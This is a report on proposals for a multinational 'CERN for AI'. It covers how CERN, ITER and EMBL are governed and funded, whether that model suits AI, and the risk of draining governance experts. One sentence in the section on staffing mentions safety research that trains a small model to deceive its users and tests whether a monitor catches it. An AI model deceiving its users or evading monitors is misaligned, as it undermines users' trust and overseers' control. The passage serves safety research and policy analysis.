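# A CERN for AI: multinational AI research institutes and the competition for governance experts

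## What do people mean by a "CERN for AI"?

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed research institute for artificial intelligence (AI) that several countries would fund and govern together. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. CERN is an appealing model because its member states pool money for machines that few of them could afford alone, and because its scientists share their results with the world. People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" since 2017, but they disagree about what it means. Some want an open academic laboratory, while others want one organisation with the sole legal right to build the most advanced AI.

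AI's counterpart to the particle accelerator is an expensive data centre full of specialised chips. Researchers call the chips' computing power *compute* and measure it in chips, chip-hours or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training, the stage at which an AI model learns from large amounts of data, takes more compute than any other part of development. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare CERN with the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER. All three had fixed costs beyond the budgets of individual universities and even some countries, so governments paid for the equipment together. They suggest that governments could use a CERN for AI to jointly fund a large computing cluster, and possibly the factories that make the chips. Costs are highest for *frontier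 AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are built by companies known as frontier developers.

### How the phrase spread

According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed the idea at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. He explained his reasoning that year in a New York Times essay, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He wrote that university laboratories were too small to build a machine that could really read, because the task needs simultaneous advances in several subfields, each of which could occupy a laboratory for a lifetime. Companies such as Google and Facebook had the money, he argued, but tended to spend it on narrow problems like placing advertisements. Marcus envied CERN's tightly defined projects and thousands of scientists. Even OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, looked tiny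 to him by comparison. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good.

Marcus was wrong about the companies, which within a few years had built models that read and summarise text well, without any international mission. OpenAI was near the front. People still called for a CERN for AI, but while Marcus had complained that companies aimed too low, later advocates have more often worried that a few companies have moved too far ahead of everyone else.

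The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), a network that AI scientists started in 2018, took up the phrase. *A European Vision for AI* lists "brand recognition" similar to CERN's among the network's aims, and CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* describes the idea as a signature element of its vision since 2018. CLAIRE proposed a central hub with a network of existing laboratories around it. It wanted money for fellowships at every career stage from master's student upwards, and for "moonshot" projects that the network would develop and the hub would scale up. It also wanted funders to look at a researcher's track record instead of demanding long proposals.

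The European Commission, the EU's executive, partly took up the idea in 2020, when its white paper called for a "lighthouse centre" of AI research. Holger Hoos, a professor at Leiden University and a leading figure in CLAIRE, saw this as a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN. Other scientists were less keen, according to the headline of Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*. Three years later Hoos and Irgens, both on CLAIRE's board, wrote that the United States had pulled further ahead and that Europe still lacked scale and focus.

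On 18 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen (2024) promised to propose a European AI Research Council where Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The promise, made in *Europe's Choice*, her programme for a second term as Commission president, is one sentence long and specifies no budget, membership or legal form. It appears in a chapter on productivity, shortly after a pledge of supercomputing capacity for start-ups and industry, so the motive seems to have been at least as much economic as scientific.

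Von der Leyen repeated the comparison at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where she announced €200 billion of investment. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that Switzerland, though home to CERN, might have only a limited part in the new project because it is not an EU member. Some researchers reject the comparison. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, none of the Commission's initiatives includes a CERN for AI, because CERN is based on a treaty between states and takes only public money.

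### What the institute would produce

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. It found four main meanings:

- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to keep Europe competitive in compute
- a joint project to build frontier models

This account of the catalogue comes from a comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter wrote it with the AI model Claude, so the totals and categories are second-hand, but they fit what other sources report. GCSP, for instance, names two projects that have relied on the analogy, the EU's InvestAI programme and the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which Switzerland launched. Neither name suggests a laboratory with its own campus. GCSP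 also lists as an open question whether a CERN for AI would be a central facility, a distributed network or just a funding mechanism.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish versions of a "CERN for AI" by their technical objective. In the most general version, the institute would supply computing resources to any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models, aiming to do so safely and for broadly shared benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would work on applications such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for AI Safety" would try to help people understand and control how AI systems behave.

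Most of these proposals can be sorted by what the institute would produce and whether anyone else would be allowed to produce the same thing.

| Kind of institute | What it would produce | May others do the same work? |
|---|---|---|
| Public research laboratory | Scientific results, applications, shared computing | Yes |
| Safety institute | Safety research, sometimes tests of models | Yes |
| Public frontier developer | Frontier models | Yes |
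| Sole legal developer | Frontier models | No |

Marcus's reading mission and CLAIRE's hub are public research laboratories. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a paper from Stanford University by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, proposes another, the Multilateral AI Research Institute. Such an institute could succeed without training a model that rivals those of the big companies, because its purpose is to produce knowledge and provide access to equipment.

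The safety version responds to the lack of a single global institution for research on safer AI, which Chatham House, the London think tank, pointed out. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Canada had each set up a national AI safety institute around the time of the first international summits on the subject. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of an eventual need for a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes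 the interview at second hand.

A public frontier developer would cost far more than either. *CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues for a European institute that builds trustworthy frontier models. The think tank's *EU needs a CERN moment* estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, equal to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* presents the plan as a deliberate departure from earlier proposals, which it says focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia, and argues that a European developer could win a market share worth trillions of euros. European governments have so far committed much less. The laboratory announced in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) starts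 with a little over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

An institute that trains models must also decide who gets access to them, a problem that physicists do not have with a measurement of the Higgs boson. Sastry and colleagues describe three options. The institute could keep the model itself and let customers in all the participating countries use it through an online interface. It could also give a licensed company or agency in each country the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. That would require extremely strong security against theft. Finally, it could publish the weights if the risks seemed low enough, perhaps after better models had overtaken the first one.

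### Whether anyone else could do the same work

Most proposals leave companies and universities free to carry on as before. An institute that works alongside other laboratories and has no exclusive rights is a *shared institute*. A *monopoly institute* is the only organization allowed to develop AI above a set level. This distinction matters more than what the institute produces, because a shared institute needs only money and willing members, while a monopoly institute also needs a law banning everyone else from such development and somebody to enforce it.

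The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an arrangement close to a monopoly. A CERN for AI would concentrate frontier training runs in one facility and share the finished models with others. A separate agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor compliance. The agency's power would come from import restrictions on chips, which would allow only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices to build up large amounts of compute. The best-known proposal for an outright monopoly is MAGIC, a 2023 plan by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a single multinational consortium.

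Such a monopoly is at least imaginable because regulators could enforce it by controlling chips. As Sastry and colleagues explain, data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control, but a large cluster of AI chips is a physical object that draws a lot of power, and only a few firms can make the chips. A regulator can find the hardware, count it and deny people access to it. Compute therefore matters in this debate both because its price gives countries a reason to share it and because enforcing a monopoly would depend on being able to detect it.

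Some plans fall between the two kinds. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues for pooling the resources of countries and companies in one civilian development effort. He compares it to people combining forces to put up a better and safer building. If most of the leading companies joined, few serious competitors would remain, even without a ban. Brundage admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level". He thinks nobody has written a detailed plan that addresses doubts about feasibility and the interests of the companies and governments that would have to take part.

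Sastry and colleagues also consider a monopoly, in which much of frontier development moves into one international institution, though it is not one of their four versions. Safety and security might be easier to ensure there if each additional developer brings large risks. They also note that several laboratories trying different approaches to safety may learn faster than one. Rival states could build trust by raising their contributions step by step, because the more a country puts into the joint project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of similar size. In the worst case, though, an oppressive government could capture the organisation and its technology. They find no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body.

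It is hard to say how much support each version has. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that almost nobody argues openly for combining a pause in private development with a merger of the leading companies. It says most advocates want either a new laboratory that builds models or a research centre, often without specifying which. This is the impression of one campaigner who would prefer a treaty and inspectors, but von der Leyen's single sentence is a fair example of the vagueness.

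### The people an institute would need

Safety research and governance work are easy to confuse because people with the same training often do both. *Safety research* is technical work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and hard to misuse. A safety researcher might train a small model to deceive its users and then check whether a monitoring tool catches it. *Governance work* means writing, negotiating and applying rules for AI, and checking that they are followed. It includes regulation, standards, inspection and treaty verification. For example, a technical specialist at the EU's AI Office works with outside experts on the thresholds that put the EU's AI Act into practice. Testing a model on behalf of a government is also governance work, even when the tester uses a safety researcher's methods. A "CERN for AI" that tested models for its member states would therefore do some governance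 work.

All of these institutes would have to recruit, and many of the people they would want already work in safety research or governance. A well-funded institute with plenty of compute could hire them away from regulators, standards bodies, government testing teams or company safety teams. This report calls that loss *expert diversion*. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) raised a version of this concern about an international safety project, which might draw safety researchers away from the companies that develop frontier models. Advocates of a European institute also expect to compete for talent. The Centre for Future Generations wants it to follow the example of the government AI safety institutes, which managed to hire prominent researchers. Those institutes do governance work, and a new employer that followed their example might recruit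 some of its best candidates from them.

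## How is CERN governed, paid for and staffed?

European states set up CERN under a treaty they signed in Paris in July 1953. Most of the scientists who work there are employed somewhere else. CERN says that about 3,700 employees design, build and run its facilities, and that more than 12,400 scientists from institutions in over 80 countries use them. An AI institute on the same model might therefore hire far fewer people than it serves.

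### The Council

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts a Council of member states in charge. The Council sets policy, approves research programmes, adopts the budget and decides how many staff CERN may have. Each of the 25 member states has one vote and may send two delegates, who must agree on how to cast that vote. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one delegate represents the government's administration and the other represents the country's scientists.

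Decisions that commit members for years need more than a simple majority:

| Decision | Majority needed |
|---|---|
| Admit a new member state | All member states |
| Amend the Convention | Written acceptance by all member states |
| Approve or change a major new programme | Two-thirds of all member states |
| Set the scale of contributions | Two-thirds of all member states |
| Appoint or dismiss the Director-General | Two-thirds of all member states |
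| Expel a member that fails its obligations | Two-thirds of all member states |
| Adopt the budget | Two-thirds of the member states represented and voting |
| Most other matters | More than half of the member states represented and voting |

A decision that requires two-thirds of all 25 member states needs 17 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Abstentions do not count in ordinary votes. The Council's quorum is 13 states, so if only 13 attended and all voted, seven could carry an ordinary decision.

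Contested votes are rare because the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. Its rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) let it require consensus on decisions of major importance, meaning general support without a vote and without any member voicing an objection. One state can therefore hold up a decision even if it would be outvoted under the Convention's majority rules. Votes on new members and senior appointments are secret, and any two states can demand a secret ballot on anything else.

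Members can also opt out of some of CERN's programmes. Each must join at least one programme within the Convention's "basic programme", which covers the main accelerators. A state pays only for the programmes it joins, and has no vote on most matters that concern only other programmes. States that want an expensive new machine can therefore build it without charging the rest, if two-thirds of all members approve.

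A member may leave by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. CERN plans its machines decades ahead, so it depends on governments choosing to stay. CERN can also end a partnership for political reasons. In 2022 its Council decided to stop cooperating with Russia and Belarus, neither of which was a member, and the cooperation ended when their agreements expired in 2024.

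### The Director-General and the committees

The Council appoints a Director-General, usually for five years, to manage the laboratory. Mark Thomson holds the post in 2026. The Director-General proposes the other directors, prepares the budget and attends Council meetings without a vote. CERN's Convention forbids the Director-General and the staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them.

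Two committees advise the Council, which weighs the scientific merit of proposed research against its cost. The Scientific Policy Committee judges whether the research is worth doing. Its members are scientists, some of them from countries outside CERN, whom the Council appoints for their scientific standing without regard to nationality. The Finance Committee consists of officials from every member state and examines the budget before the Council sees it. *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017) says that the Finance Committee also approves the award of contracts.

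The Finance Committee also gives large contributors extra weight. To recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed a simple majority of the states voting, and the states in favour had to pay at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay 58%, so under such a rule the other 21 members cannot pass anything unless at least one of those four agrees.

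When the committee declines to recommend a proposal, the Council discusses it and sends it back to the committee or to CERN's management. If the committee declines a second time, the Council may vote anyway, with one vote per state. The large contributors can force a proposal to be reconsidered and win changes to it, but they have no veto, because a majority of smaller states can still outvote them on an ordinary decision.

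### Who pays, and how much

The Convention ties each country's contribution to its net national income, averaged over the three most recent years with available statistics. Net national income is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year, after an allowance for the wearing out of buildings and machines. The basic rule is:

*country's share = country's average national income ÷ combined average national income of all members*

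The country then pays that share of the total the Council has asked members to contribute. CERN has to convert national incomes into Swiss francs to compare them. CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011*, for example, took national incomes for 2007 to 2009 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics, and converted them at recent exchange rates from the Swiss National Bank. For Bulgaria and Romania, it estimated national income as 72.3% of gross domestic product.

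The Netherlands' share of member states' contributions for 2026 is exactly 5.06%, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. Members owe CHF 1,232,149,900 in total, so the Dutch bill is CHF 62,346,750 after rounding, or about CHF 3.50 per resident. If no special adjustment applied, the share also means that Dutch residents earned about 5% of the combined income of residents of all the member states.

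The Council can cap the percentage that any one state pays towards a programme, and it can reduce a state's bill in special circumstances, such as a low income per person. Bills still vary widely because states differ in size. Germany owes CHF 251.9 million for 2026, about 121 times Estonia's CHF 2.1 million, but each has one vote in the Council.

New members pay an entry fee towards machines that earlier members already bought. When Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025, it owed a special contribution of CHF 4.1 million, or 1.25 times its full annual payment. Under the Convention, such fees reduce the other members' payments, so a country gains little by waiting for others to take the early risk.

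Member states provided CHF 1,227.5 million of CERN's CHF 1,438.3 million income in 2025, or 85%. Associate members, which pay less and have fewer rights, added CHF 40.9 million, and the EU CHF 10.1 million. CERN's Convention also allows gifts whose conditions fit its purposes, and donations came to CHF 13.9 million, about 1% of income. Critics of the European Commission's AI plans are therefore nearly right to say that CERN takes only public money.

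Full members pay reliably. CERN was still owed only 0.1% of their 2025 contributions, compared with 50% of associate members' contributions. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the Council accepts that the state could not avoid falling behind.

Governments also watch how much of the money comes back to their own companies. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 5% of the budget and whose firms win 4% of the supply contracts scores 0.8, and CERN calls any member with a score below 1 "poorly balanced". CERN also tracks the balance of recruitment between countries. In 2025, 38% of newly arrived staff came from member states that it considered poorly balanced in this respect, up from 21% the year before. CERN keeps this count because it has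 to satisfy 25 finance ministries as well as hire talented people.

CERN's members pay much less in total than some of the plans for AI would cost. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to build a frontier AI developer that would cost about €10 billion a year, several times the members' combined contributions.

### The ban on military work and the duty to publish

Article II of the Convention says that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. The two rules support each other, since having to publish results makes it harder to develop a weapon in secret.

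Both rules bind CERN itself and leave its members a good deal of freedom. A member state may run a weapons programme at home, and its military may read CERN's papers like anyone else. The Convention asks members to make it easier for people and scientific information to move between countries, but a state may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

The Convention also limits CERN to laboratories for research on high-energy particles and to international cooperation in nuclear research, including theory, training and the exchange of scientists. Expanding into an unrelated field, or dropping the ban on military work, would require written acceptance from every member.

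In 2025 CERN also spent CHF 9.9 million on SCOAP3, a partnership of libraries, funders and research centres that pays publishers to make particle physics articles free to read.

### Who builds what

CERN builds and runs the accelerators, which bring beams of particles almost to the speed of light and make them collide. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland. Huge detectors at four points on the ring record what comes out of the collisions. The experiments built around these detectors are called ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, and CERN does not run them the way it runs the accelerator.

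Each experiment belongs to a collaboration, a group of universities and laboratories that agree to build a detector together and share its data. CERN is one of the participating institutes. The others sign agreements on which parts they will supply and how they will split the running costs, and they pay for both with grants from their own governments. In ATLAS, each institute has a vote on a collaboration board, which elects a physicist as spokesperson to lead the experiment. SHiP, a smaller experiment now in preparation, already involves 42 institutes from 18 countries.

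In 2025 CERN spent CHF 304.7 million on its accelerator programme and less on the experiments: CHF 63.4 million on its own part in the four large LHC experiments, about CHF 51 million on upgrading the LHC detectors and CHF 65 million on scientific support. ATLAS had the equivalent of only about 50 full-time CERN staff, while 1,200 doctoral students were working on it. Across all the experiments at CERN there were 3,677 doctoral students, and CERN's own doctoral programme had 258.

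Computing is shared in a similar way. The LHC experiments send their data to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, a network of computing centres in many countries that promise capacity each year. In 2025 the experiments recorded 252 petabytes of raw data, and the grid ran about 1.5 million jobs a day. CERN stores the data but does not have to own all the computers that analyse them, and physicists can do much of the work from home.

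The collaborations are also free to disagree with each other. ATLAS and CMS use different detector designs to study many of the same questions, and each can check the other's discoveries. Both announced evidence of the Higgs boson in July 2012, which made the result far more convincing than it would have been from one experiment alone.

### Who employs the scientists

Favre divides CERN's personnel into employees and "associated" people, most of whom belong to a home institution. The largest associated group is the *users*, scientists who work with CERN's facilities while employed by a university or laboratory at home. Most of the rest are students and visitors.

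| Group | Number in 2025 | Main employer or funder | Usual length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,681 full-time equivalents | CERN | Five years at first, then permanent for some |
| Fellows and graduates | 1,235 | CERN | Two to three years |
| Doctoral students in CERN's programme | 258 | CERN, with a university that awards the degree | Up to three years |
| Users | 12,639 | Home university or laboratory | From short visits to several years |

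Staff include engineers, technicians, computer specialists and administrators as well as physicists. In 2025, 35% of them had fixed-term contracts and the rest had permanent ones. A new member of staff usually gets a five-year contract and may later compete for a permanent post. Staff numbers have hardly changed since 2019, but the number of fellows and graduates, who are early in their careers, rose from 770 to 1,235 over the same period. Part of that increase comes from a 2023 reform that moved some trainees into the category.

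More than 21,000 people applied for staff vacancies at CERN in 2025. CERN interviewed 720 and hired 218. A full-time staff post cost CERN about CHF 214,000 on average, including allowances, pension contributions and health insurance. Fellows and graduates cost about CHF 98,000 each.

CERN spends very little on users by comparison. In 2025 it spent CHF 36.6 million on all associated personnel, including students and visiting scientists, which is at most about CHF 2,900 for each of its 12,639 users. That user count is a poor measure of how much work users do at CERN, because a professor who visits for two weeks counts as much as a postdoctoral researcher who stays for two years.

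Home institutions pay a large part of the cost of particle physics. The salaries they pay, and most of the money they spend on detectors, do not appear in CERN's budget. A government that copied only that budget would have accelerators but too few people to use them.

### A physicist's stay at CERN

Suppose a postdoctoral physicist at a Dutch university wants to work on the new silicon tracker that will replace the innermost part of the ATLAS detector. Her research group already belongs to the ATLAS collaboration and has promised to help build the tracker. The university pays her from a research grant, and for the first year she tests parts in its laboratory.

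When the group needs someone on site, she registers at CERN as a user. Her university confirms that it employs her and will continue to. She moves to Geneva for a year, and the university or the grant covers her travel and extra living costs. CERN gives her a desk, a computer account and access to the site. Under the Convention she must accept the Director-General's authority while she works there, which in practice means following CERN's safety rules and other conditions. The collaboration assigns her tasks, and she may answer to a team leader paid by a university in Italy or Japan.

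In Geneva she tests finished sections of the tracker, helps to install them and learns how the rest of the detector works. She then returns to the Netherlands, where she teaches, supervises students and analyses ATLAS data over the grid. Her name appears on the collaboration's papers alongside thousands of others. The university goes without her for a year, then gets her back with more knowledge.

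If she had become a CERN fellow instead, the university would have lost her to another employer for two or three years, and perhaps for good. CERN does recruit fellows, but on a much smaller scale. The Convention also requires CERN to cooperate as fully as possible with laboratories in its member states and avoid repeating their research. This was a useful promise because some physicists feared at the time that CERN would drain national laboratories.

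### ITER and the trouble with paying in parts

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shares costs differently. The EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006. The EU, as host, covers about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six members cover about 9% each. Members contribute roughly nine-tenths of this *in kind*, as finished parts instead of money.

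Each member has a domestic agency that places contracts with its own companies and ships the parts to France. A central ITER Organization is responsible for the design and assembles the machine. The members wanted this arrangement because each hoped its industry would learn to build fusion reactors, so they split up even single components. For instance, Europe and South Korea share the manufacture of the nine steel sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and Europe and Japan share the work on the large magnets around it.

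This makes the project hard to manage. If engineers in France change the design of a part, a domestic agency on another continent may have to renegotiate a contract, and its government has to pay any extra cost. If one member delivers late, this holds up parts from the others. The central organisation is responsible for the finished machine but does not control most of the spending. Members do not have to report what their parts actually cost, so nobody knows the total.

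In 2006 ITER's members expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to produce, in 2016, its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. Later cost estimates passed €20 billion, and a 2016 schedule moved the first plasma to December 2025. In July 2024 the ITER Organization replaced that schedule with one under which research would begin in 2034 and fusion with the intended fuel in 2039, at an additional cost of about €5 billion. The pandemic caused some of the latest delay. Engineers had also found that the edges of some vacuum vessel sectors were too uneven to weld as planned and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes.

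ITER's problems had other causes besides payment in kind. Nobody had built a reactor like it before, and the first cost estimates were optimistic. CERN pays for most of its accelerators in cash, but it still disclosed a large cost overrun on the LHC in 2001, and the collider started in 2008 instead of 2005.

CERN also has some experience of this problem, because member and non-member countries supply parts for its current upgrade of the LHC. In 2025 CERN recorded special contributions to the upgrade worth CHF 6.1 million, less than half of the CHF 12.7 million it had expected, mainly because outside partners were late. Slow contracting delayed magnets from Japan. American delays in making crab cavities, devices that deflect the beams so that more particles collide, held up assembly in Canada, a smaller version of the difficulty ITER has faced. CERN still expected to begin the main installation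 on time in July 2026. A central laboratory can absorb such delays more easily when it controls most of the money and most of the other parts.

Members of a shared AI institute could contribute chips or access to national supercomputers without much harm, since one working cluster does not depend on another. Splitting the design of a single machine among the members' favourite companies would be far riskier.

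### EMBL and its six sites

An institute can share its costs as CERN does without putting everything in one place. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) grew out of talks in Geneva in the early 1960s between the physicist Leo Szilard, the biologists James Watson and John Kendrew, and CERN's Director-General, Victor Weisskopf, about whether biology should have a similar laboratory. European governments founded it in 1974, with Kendrew as its first head. Like CERN, it has a treaty, a council in which each member state has one vote, a Director-General, and contributions based on national income.

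EMBL employs more than 1,800 people at six sites. Much of its basic research takes place at its headquarters in Heidelberg. The Hamburg and Grenoble sites are next to large physics facilities, where biologists use intense X-rays and neutrons to work out the structure of proteins. The European Bioinformatics Institute, EMBL's site at Hinxton, near Cambridge, keeps public databases of genes and proteins that scientists use worldwide. The Rome site focuses on neurobiology and how cells control their genes, and the Barcelona site on tissues and organs.

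Most biology equipment fits in an ordinary laboratory, so biologists had less reason than physicists to gather around one machine, and EMBL could put its sites near useful neighbours. EMBL also employs its research groups directly, although most of its scientists leave after a limited number of years. This makes it a closer model than CERN for an AI institute that wants its own researchers. It is also a more demanding model, because EMBL has to recruit its researchers, whereas CERN can rely on researchers employed by universities.

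## Does what worked for particle physics carry over to AI?

Particle physicists needed one very expensive machine, nobody could sell what they discovered with it, and no company was competing with them. AI research differs in all three respects. A laboratory that studies risks can still do its work despite these differences, but they would severely hamper a public developer of frontier models.

In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, Elliot Jones calls a CERN for AI a credible way to advance some parts of safety research, but warns that it could be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, wants an international body to study AI's risks, but doubts that governments could model it on CERN.

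### One machine or many chips

A partly built collider is useless, so European states had to pool their money for the LHC or go without it. AI chips can be bought in any number. A university group can do useful work with a few dozen, and a country can buy more whenever it has the money, so much of the physicists' reason for sharing doesn't apply to AI.

The biggest training runs are harder to divide between institutions than the chips are. To train a frontier model, engineers link many thousands of chips so closely that they work as a single computer, and the same number spread across twenty universities would work much less well. Other research needs much less computing power. Jones thinks that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, may not require access to the latest models.

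Buying chips in batches also saves time. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the LHC. Jones expects an AI institute could grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects because it could keep adding chips and servers. It would still need buildings, electricity and scarce chips, but its researchers could start work on the first batch. One late delivery would not hold up everything else the way late deliveries have at ITER.

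AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, whereas the LHC started in 2008 and CERN expects an upgraded version to begin operating around 2030 with ten times as many collisions. If an institute spent €10 billion on chips that lasted five years, it would need €2 billion a year to replace them, which is more than CERN's entire annual income. Even then, it would only stay the same size while the companies grew. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

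CERN's funding model suits this kind of bill better than a one-off grant would, because members pay every year and almost always on time. According to Frazier, some members pay from their foreign policy budgets, which governments are less likely to cut. The LHC's computing grid may be a better precedent than the collider, because an AI institute could also use computing centres in many countries for research that does not need one large cluster.

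### Results that people can sell or misuse

Discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be sold, and Frazier thinks CERN's focus on pure science has spared its members quarrels over revenue. But AI models earn a lot of money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts annualised revenue around the start of the year at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. If an institute owned a similar product, its members would argue about who should profit from it, where to put the data centre and whose companies should get access first. CERN's members already keep track of how supply contracts are shared among them, even though they have no product to divide.

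An institute could avoid most of these arguments by doing work that has little market value. Jones suggests robustness tests, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. Companies might not supply enough of these because others would get much of the benefit. Frazier would go further and prohibit commercial research in the founding treaty. Neither idea would help a public frontier developer, because its supporters at the Centre for Future Generations count a share of the AI market among its main benefits.

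CERN's duty to publish is also harder to copy, because AI research can help people carry out attacks in a way that a paper about the Higgs boson can't. If an institute publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough compute can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards, and the institute can't take the weights back. Even a study of a model's weaknesses may show people how to exploit them. Jones also warns that researchers might need their own copies of companies' models to test them properly, and that those copies could spread before anyone had finished the tests.

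An institute could still publish its methods and most of its findings while holding back model weights and working attacks. Security researchers do something similar when they report a software flaw to the developer before telling the public. But at CERN, openness also reassures members that nobody is doing secret military work. Particle collision research has only distant military uses, if any, whereas governments are eager to use AI in defence. An AI institute with secrets would have to reassure its members another way, perhaps by letting experts from each country inspect the restricted work.

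### Companies that are already ahead

No company runs a rival to the LHC, but companies produced over 90% of notable frontier AI models in 2025, according to an extract from the AI Index in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. They also have far more money than any public laboratory. Amazon alone expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which also counts the investment plans of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI.

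| Money | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five technology companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Private investment in US AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Private investment in European AI companies, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| US government contracts and grants for AI, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
| European public contracts for AI, 2013–2024 | $3.7 billion | Stanford HAI |
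| Proposed European frontier developer, three years | €30–35 billion | Centre for Future Generations |
| CERN's income, 2025 | CHF 1.4 billion | CERN |

The five companies plan to spend about $2.3 billion a day, which is more than CERN receives in a year. The proposed European developer's three-year budget would cover less than three weeks of that spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $828 billion covers all kinds of infrastructure, and companies use much of it to serve customers. A research institute would not have to match it, but a public developer would have to compete with these companies, and the gap is widening. Private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in Europe.

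Governments can spend heavily on AI when they treat it as industrial policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state-backed funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. But that money went to China's own firms. It is harder to persuade a government to fund a laboratory it shares with its rivals.

Jones also expects that a safety institute would not have the most capable models itself, so it would depend on companies to explain how they had built theirs. Even when companies publish what they learn, outsiders hear about it late. Aerospace manufacturers must share information to meet safety requirements. Without a similar law for AI, each company could decide what the institute saw, and might influence its research that way. Jones thinks a council of many states would offer some protection. It would probably work better against a domineering member state than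 against a company whose model every member wanted to examine.

If several AI companies gave a public institute access to their models, its researchers could compare them side by side, which no company can easily do with its competitors' unreleased work. Jones thinks CERN's legal status would be useful for such an institute, because an intergovernmental organisation is better insulated from political pressure than a national laboratory.

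Recruitment would be harder than at CERN, which had almost a hundred applicants for each staff job it filled in 2025. Physicists who want to work on the world's largest collider have to go to CERN, while AI researchers can choose among several rich employers. Frazier notes that companies have already hired experts away from universities and the public sector, and Jones adds that a laboratory without the best models may be less attractive to work at. Some researchers would accept lower pay in exchange for a public mission, plenty of compute and the freedom to publish. Leaving most scientists on university payrolls, as CERN does, would also help, as long as universities can keep them.

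### CERN's agreement with Mistral

In October 2026 CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI developer, to build what CERN calls a Large Physics Model. At present a chain of specialised programs turns the signals from a detector into a list of particles that physicists can analyse. CERN wants to train a single model on billions of simulated collisions to do that whole job, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors.

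The model is called FLARE, according to *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026). It would first handle only jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce, and then, in a second phase, entire collisions. Maurizio Pierini, who leads CERN's work on AI, told Duncombe that the second phase might fail but would be "a big deal" if it worked. He expects FLARE to be about as complex as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that the partners disclosed no budget or timeline.

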